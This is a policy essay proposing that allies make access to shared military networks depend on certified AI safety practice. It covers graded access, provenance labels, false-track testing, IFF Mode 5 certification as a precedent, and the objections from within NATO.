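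## How allies could make interoperability depend on safety practice

Allies can ask to see test results for each other's systems, while rivals mostly have to judge each other's machines from the outside. Allies can also refuse to connect a system that fails. That refusal matters because allied forces depend on interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to exchange data and act together.

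Allies already require common technical standards and, for some equipment, independent certification. They could also make access to their networks depend on limits to what a connected machine may do by itself, but this is only a proposal, and there is no public evidence that any coalition does it.

### How one member's error spreads

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's plan for linking its forces with those of its allies, and it covers many separate programs. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025) describes the ideal, in which every approved partner can view and act on data from every other partner's command systems. According to GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, the plan would help the military move away from having analysts enter data by hand. That would save time, but it would also remove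 a person who might notice an absurd report.

Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes an early American demonstration in which a space sensor detected a simulated enemy ship but couldn't identify it. The network automatically sent a reconnaissance system to take a closer look. A command aircraft or post then used AI to choose a weapon and passed the target to a nearby destroyer. The closer look provided new evidence to check the first sensor's detection. Without it, a mistake by that sensor could have reached the destroyer.

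Lin-Greenberg warns that flawed data from one country can have cascading effects across an alliance. Some members also protect their data less well than others, so a rival that wants to insert false data will attack the member with the weakest defences.

One of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3), as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The Arms Control Association adds the qualification "where appropriate". A coastal radar could therefore become a nuclear-adjacent system even if its owner has no nuclear weapons.

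Suppose that ten countries share a network and that each has a 1% chance per year of injecting a serious false track, such as a missile that doesn't exist. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₁₀)

where *p*₁ to *p*₁₀ are the members' own chances. The figures below are illustrative.

| Network | Yearly chance of a serious false track |
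|---|---|
| Ten members at 1% each | 9.6% |
| Eight members at 1% and two at 5% | 16.7% |
| The eight careful members alone | 7.7% |
| All ten, with a check that stops four in five false tracks from the two careless members | 9.6% |

Expelling the two careless members cuts the risk by more than half. But a good check on their data removes most of the excess risk and lets the alliance keep using their radars, which is the main reason to prefer graded access to a choice between full access and expulsion.

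The calculation changes if all the members use the same software. If one program caused every error, the yearly chance of a false report would be only 1%, but all ten countries would report the same false attack and seem to confirm one another. Members should therefore agree on how well a system must perform but remain free to buy different ones.

The shared network is still far from complete. In July 2025 the inspector general found that the Pentagon was sharing classified data with allies over many separate, bilateral networks. In June 2026 an American officer complained of 11 separate secret networks on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, according to *A New Vision for Mission Partner Networking*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. The inspector general reasonably treats the separate networks as an obstacle because they slow allies down, but they also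 keep errors from spreading. If nine of the ten countries were linked only to the tenth, and the tenth did not pass on what it received, each of the nine would be exposed only to its own errors and the tenth's, and its yearly chance of being exposed to one would be about 2%.

### A scheme for conditional access

Allies could join their existing rules into a scheme with eight steps:

1. Members agree on limits. For each kind of connected system, they write down what it may do by itself, against which targets, where and for how long, and who may lift each limit.
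2. Each member gathers test evidence. Evaluators replay recorded sensor data with false tracks planted in it. They count how many the software passes on and how many the crew catches.
3. A body independent of the manufacturer certifies the system. The certificate names the software version, and any update that could affect safety needs a new test.
4. Members grant access in grades, according to the certificate.
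5. Every report carries a label with the sensor that produced it, the software that interpreted it, the software's confidence, and the name or post of any person who approved it.
6. Members report incidents to each other quickly, including false tracks that somebody caught in time.
7. Members lower a system's grade when its owner breaks a limit, hides an incident or installs an untested update.
8. The owner finds the cause, corrects it and repeats the test, and members then restore the grade.

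Four grades would probably be enough:

| Grade | What the system may do |
|---|---|
| Receive | Show its owner the shared picture, but add nothing to it |
| Display | Put reports on other members' screens, marked as unconfirmed |
| Combine | Supply data that other members' software merges with their own |
| Direct | Steer another member's sensors or weapons, within the agreed limits |

The labels would require the least new development. The inspector general found in 2025 that the Pentagon had no standard for tagging data on its partner networks. AFCEA's *What the J6 Wants You To Know* reports that by June 2026 American officials were urging manufacturers to adopt ACP 240, which sets out a common framework for descriptive tags and access controls for NATO and the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Isode's *Data Centric Security and Federated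 Mission Networking* (2026) describes NATO's standards for confidentiality labels, STANAG 4774 and 4778. Software already uses such labels to control who may see a document. With a few more fields, it could also control whether a report that no person has checked may reach a weapon.

Setting the rule for suspension is harder, because serious false tracks are rare. Suppose members know that two of the ten countries have a 5% yearly chance of causing one, but don't know which two. If a country then causes one this year, the chance that it is one of the careless two is

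(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 56%

A rule that expelled a country after one incident would be wrong 44% of the time. Smaller errors happen more often and so provide more information, as long as countries report them. Countries will report more of them if honestly reporting an error lowers their grade by one for a few weeks and hiding an error brings a much larger penalty.

Horowitz has proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, as a forum where states would share information about military systems that use machine learning. He has the United States and China in mind, but allies could start such a forum sooner because they already exchange secrets.

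### One radar feed, from detection to readmission

For example, a coastal ally might connect a radar whose software has earned the "combine" grade. The software might then report four cruise missiles flying low towards an allied air base that hosts nuclear-capable aircraft. The report's label would show that it came from one radar, that the software was 85% confident, and that no person had approved it.

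The same detection soon arrives again in a neighbour's intelligence summary. Because both reports carry the radar's label, the fusion software at the allied headquarters counts them as one piece of evidence. The feed lacks the "direct" grade, so the base can't use it to aim its interceptors. The members have also agreed to keep unchecked reports out of the channel that supplies nuclear warning centres.

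A duty officer at headquarters sees the alert and asks for data from a second radar and an aircraft on patrol. Neither shows anything. After 90 seconds the officer marks the tracks as false.

The ally's engineers find that an update three days earlier had changed the filter that removes echoes from wind turbines, and that nobody had repeated the test. The ally reports this within the hour, and two other countries that use the same program check their own radars. Members lower the feed to "display", so officers can still see it but software can't merge it. Six weeks later, the corrected version passes a test that now includes turbines, and the feed returns to its earlier grade.

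If the missiles had been real, the 90-second check would have taken time the base needed to shoot them down. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour travels more than 22 kilometres in that time, which may be most of the distance at which a radar near the ground can detect it. The scheme should therefore restrict only what a distant ally's software can trigger, and leave the base's defences free to fire at missiles that their own radar detects.

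### What existing rules require

NATO's standardization agreements, known as STANAGs, cover thousands of systems and processes, from refuelling equipment to satellite images. Members that sign one agree to implement a common standard, but each is responsible for its own implementation. A STANAG could define the label or the planted-error test, but it would not by itself give anyone the power to disconnect a country that ignored the standard.

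Federated Mission Networking (FMN) comes closer, because its rules govern who can connect. It grew out of the network NATO built for its mission in Afghanistan, where forces from more than three dozen countries could not easily exchange data at first. Its members agree on specifications and check one another's systems, but keep command of their own forces, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023). It now has 43 members, which include countries and NATO itself.

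Sweden's experience suggests that countries will work hard for access. *Sweden Joins USAREUR-AF Mission Partner Network* (Coats, 2025) reports that Swedish and American planners spent more than a year on testing and coordination before they linked Sweden's secret network to the network of the US Army in Europe. The Army fielded the Maven Smart System on the same American network in under four months, though the comparison is a little unfair because Maven could use existing links. Still, a safety check designed around the pace of joining a network could easily miss software added later.

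FMN's sanctions look mild. NATO (2025) classes a failure to meet the specifications as a "shortfall" if it weakens command of assigned forces, which suggests more a gap to repair than a reason for exclusion. The tests also focus on whether systems work together. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026) reports that participants from 46 countries ran over 30,000 tests at NATO's main interoperability exercise in 2026, including tests of how one ally's detection of an aircraft reaches the common picture through several systems. It mentions no test of limits on autonomy. The exercise would be a good place to start testing them, since organisers could plant false tracks in data participants already exchange.

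The best precedent for certification is identification friend or foe (IFF), the equipment a military aircraft or missile battery uses to check whether another is friendly. NATO has had a certification policy since 2018 for the current secure version, Mode 5. The Italian Ministry of Defence's *New Generation Identification Friend or Foe (NGIFF) National Autonomous Certification Capability (NACC)* (2025) describes how Italy applies it. Testers, who must be independent of the manufacturer, examine the device in a laboratory, then on the ground after installation, then with real aircraft in flight. The certificate covers only the configuration they tested, and the owner has to report any later change.

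Even this process is only partly independent. In the laboratory phase, the manufacturer runs the tests and the independent testers watch some of them. The Italian certification authority also got its NATO accreditation by sending information about its own procedures. A similar arrangement for AI would depend heavily on how honestly each country judged itself.

Mode 5 also has a sanction that FMN seems to lack. The United States offers the equipment only to approved countries, requires certification before they use it in operations, and supplies the secret codes, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Information on Identification, Friend or Foe (IFF) Systems* (2018). A country without current codes can't use Mode 5. Allies could enforce a safety certificate for AI in the same way, by issuing digital keys that expire unless the owner renews the certificate.

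Certifying equipment doesn't guarantee that crews will use it properly, so tests have to cover crews and procedures too. When three American F-15s were shot down over Kuwait in March 2026, it was unclear whether their IFF sets were on, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Jason Martin, an official at the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, said in June that "we have to assume there was a communication problem", although the investigation was still under way.

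NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements impose the strictest limits on authority. The United States stores nuclear bombs in several European countries whose pilots train to deliver them. American personnel keep custody of the bombs, which have permissive action links, and only the American president can release them. Allied aircraft and units also have to qualify for the role. Allies accept these intrusive conditions because the weapons belong to the United States and an accident would be catastrophic. However, the conditions restrict people and don't cover how much of the surrounding intelligence work a machine may do.

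MIL-STD-882, the American military's safety standard, offers a way to decide how much testing a system needs. It requires engineers to eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the rest, and it sets thresholds for acceptable risk (Khlaaf and Myers West, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, 2025). Engineers rate each hazard by its severity and probability, and the larger the remaining risk, the more senior the official who must accept it.

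The 2012 version of the standard also ranks software by how much control it has. Software that controls dangerous equipment with no chance for anyone to intervene needs the most rigorous work. Software that only informs an operator's decision usually needs much less, unless the operator has to act on it at once. That ranking could be badly wrong for a nuclear-adjacent system, though it makes sense for a machine tool, because the data-fusion program informing an officer may be the officer's only source of evidence. Allies who borrowed the standard would have to rank such software by whether the officer can check it.

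Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to meet established risk thresholds. They reject average human performance as the standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This is a good reason to test for unfamiliar errors. But software might make fewer serious errors than the operators it would replace, even counting unfamiliar ones. If both failed a fixed threshold, rejecting the software would keep the worse option in place. A coalition should therefore give its current crews the same planted-error test as the software.

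### Principles without a gate

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, two of which would support making interoperability conditional on safety practice. The reliability principle requires well-defined uses and testing throughout a system's life, including through certification procedures. The governability principle requires that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

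All NATO members, including the United States, have accepted these principles. In 2023 a NATO review board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. There is no public sign that NATO uses either the principles or the standard to decide which systems may connect. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* predicts that NATO will become the global test case for military AI and set standards for both interoperability and responsible use, but so far NATO has mostly kept the two separate.

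The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, asks states to review military AI for compliance with international law, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train operators to resist automation bias, test systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to deactivate any that behave in unintended ways. Horowitz counts 60 countries that have endorsed it. They include most NATO members but not China or Russia.

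The Declaration is voluntary and has no inspectors. Its first version, in February 2023, recommended a human in the loop for all nuclear decisions, but the United States removed that sentence from the final text that November. Endorsing the final text therefore involved no promise about nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association credits the initiative with the recommendation, which is accurate only for the first version.

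It is unclear whether the Trump administration still treats the Declaration as its policy. The administration has voted against a UN resolution on military AI and, in a June 2026 order (NSPM-11), told the armed forces to remove barriers to rapid deployment. Neither step cancels the Declaration, and its requirements for testing and deactivation are consistent with NSPM-11's requirement that AI be controllable. But allies probably shouldn't expect Washington to lead a scheme that slows the connection of its own systems.

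### Objections from inside the alliance

The most serious practical problem is that allies can't credibly threaten to disconnect the United States, because it supplies the Mode 5 codes, many of the satellites and much of the software. If it were one of the careless members, the eight careful ones would lose most of what makes the network useful by expelling it.

Allies could still control what their own systems do with American data. A country can require confirmation from a second sensor or an officer's approval before its missile batteries act on any foreign machine's report. Federated Mission Networking (FMN) leaves national forces under national command, so other members don't have to agree to this requirement. Small countries can also influence common rules if they know the subject well. Lin-Greenberg points to Estonia, whose expertise gave it a leading role in NATO's cyber doctrine.

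Losing even a small member can weaken the alliance's defenses. Suppose the ten countries together detect 95% of low-flying missiles, and the eight careful ones alone detect only 90%. In a war with 200 such missiles, ten more would go undetected if the other two countries were expelled. Keeping their data at the "display" grade would preserve most of that coverage, although officers would need longer to act on it.

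The cost of testing would also fall unequally. Lin-Greenberg expects alliances to split into AI "haves" and "have-nots", and compares this with the air war over Kosovo in 1999, when many NATO members had few precision weapons and a handful of allies carried out most of the campaign. A poor country might fail certification because it can't afford the tests, even if its radar is sound. A shared test centre, paid for by all members, would solve much of this problem.

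Secrecy limits how much evidence countries can exchange. A list of the false tracks that fool a radar would be very useful to an enemy. According to GAO, overly restrictive classification significantly hinders the sharing of command data even without AI. The Italian model suggests a compromise, in which a national authority sees the evidence and the country's allies see only the certificate. The allies would have to trust the authority, but they could test whether that trust is justified by planting errors in joint exercises.

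Lin-Greenberg suggests secure multiparty computation, which lets software calculate a result from several countries' data without revealing any country's data to the others. An alliance could use it to locate a missile launcher while hiding each member's images. This would encourage countries to share more, but it could also prevent an officer from looking at the image behind a doubtful result. The method therefore suits slow intelligence work better than warning, unless the country that owns the image agrees to have its own analyst check it.

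Certification may be too slow for frequently updated software. If a full test takes six months and a manufacturer issues an update every two, the certified version will always be at least three updates old. Testers could run every update against a standard library of recorded data in a day or two, and reserve flight tests and crew drills for larger changes. They would have to refresh the library, or manufacturers would learn to pass the test without making the software safer. For systems that defend against hackers, running an old version may be more dangerous than running an update that hasn't been fully tested, so an emergency update should keep a limited grade while testing continues.

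Strict conditions might also divide allies. In surveys that Lin-Greenberg cites, 72% of Germans and 74% of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans. Governments accountable to these voters will want different limits. Rules that are too strict may lead the most advanced countries to build a separate network with a few partners, while rules that are too loose may lead cautious governments to refuse to let allies use such weapons from their territory.

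Allies would disagree less if they started with a narrow subject. The United States and Singapore began their military cooperation on AI with disaster relief, and allies could begin with the labels on warning data, which don't restrict anyone's weapons. Separate networks can also help, because two groups of allies that build their warning software independently can check each other's alarms, as long as they still have a way to compare them.

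The last difficulty is that allies might loosen these requirements in wartime, as NATO has loosened its procedures before when time was short. In the late 1970s its analysts concluded that the Warsaw Pact could prepare an attack in 14 days instead of 30, which cut the time for allied deliberation from a week to four days. NATO responded by giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures without political approval. It later considered delegating authority in advance for missile defence too, where there would be no time to consult anyone.

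Members could decide in peacetime which limits a commander may waive and for how long, since a scheme that forbade all waivers would probably collapse in the first week of fighting. A waiver might expire after 12 hours unless a more senior officer renewed it, and every report produced under it would carry a mark so that other countries could treat the data with more caution. AFCEA reports that the Pentagon is designing its new coalition network to add or drop members as alliances change. The same controls would let a country lower the grade of an ally's feed during a war without cutting the ally off.

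Some limits should have no waiver, such as a rule that keeps unchecked machine reports out of nuclear warning channels. This rule would barely constrain conventional commanders, who could still use those reports to defend ships and bases. It would also matter most in wartime, when false tracks are likely to be more common and leaders are more ready to believe them.
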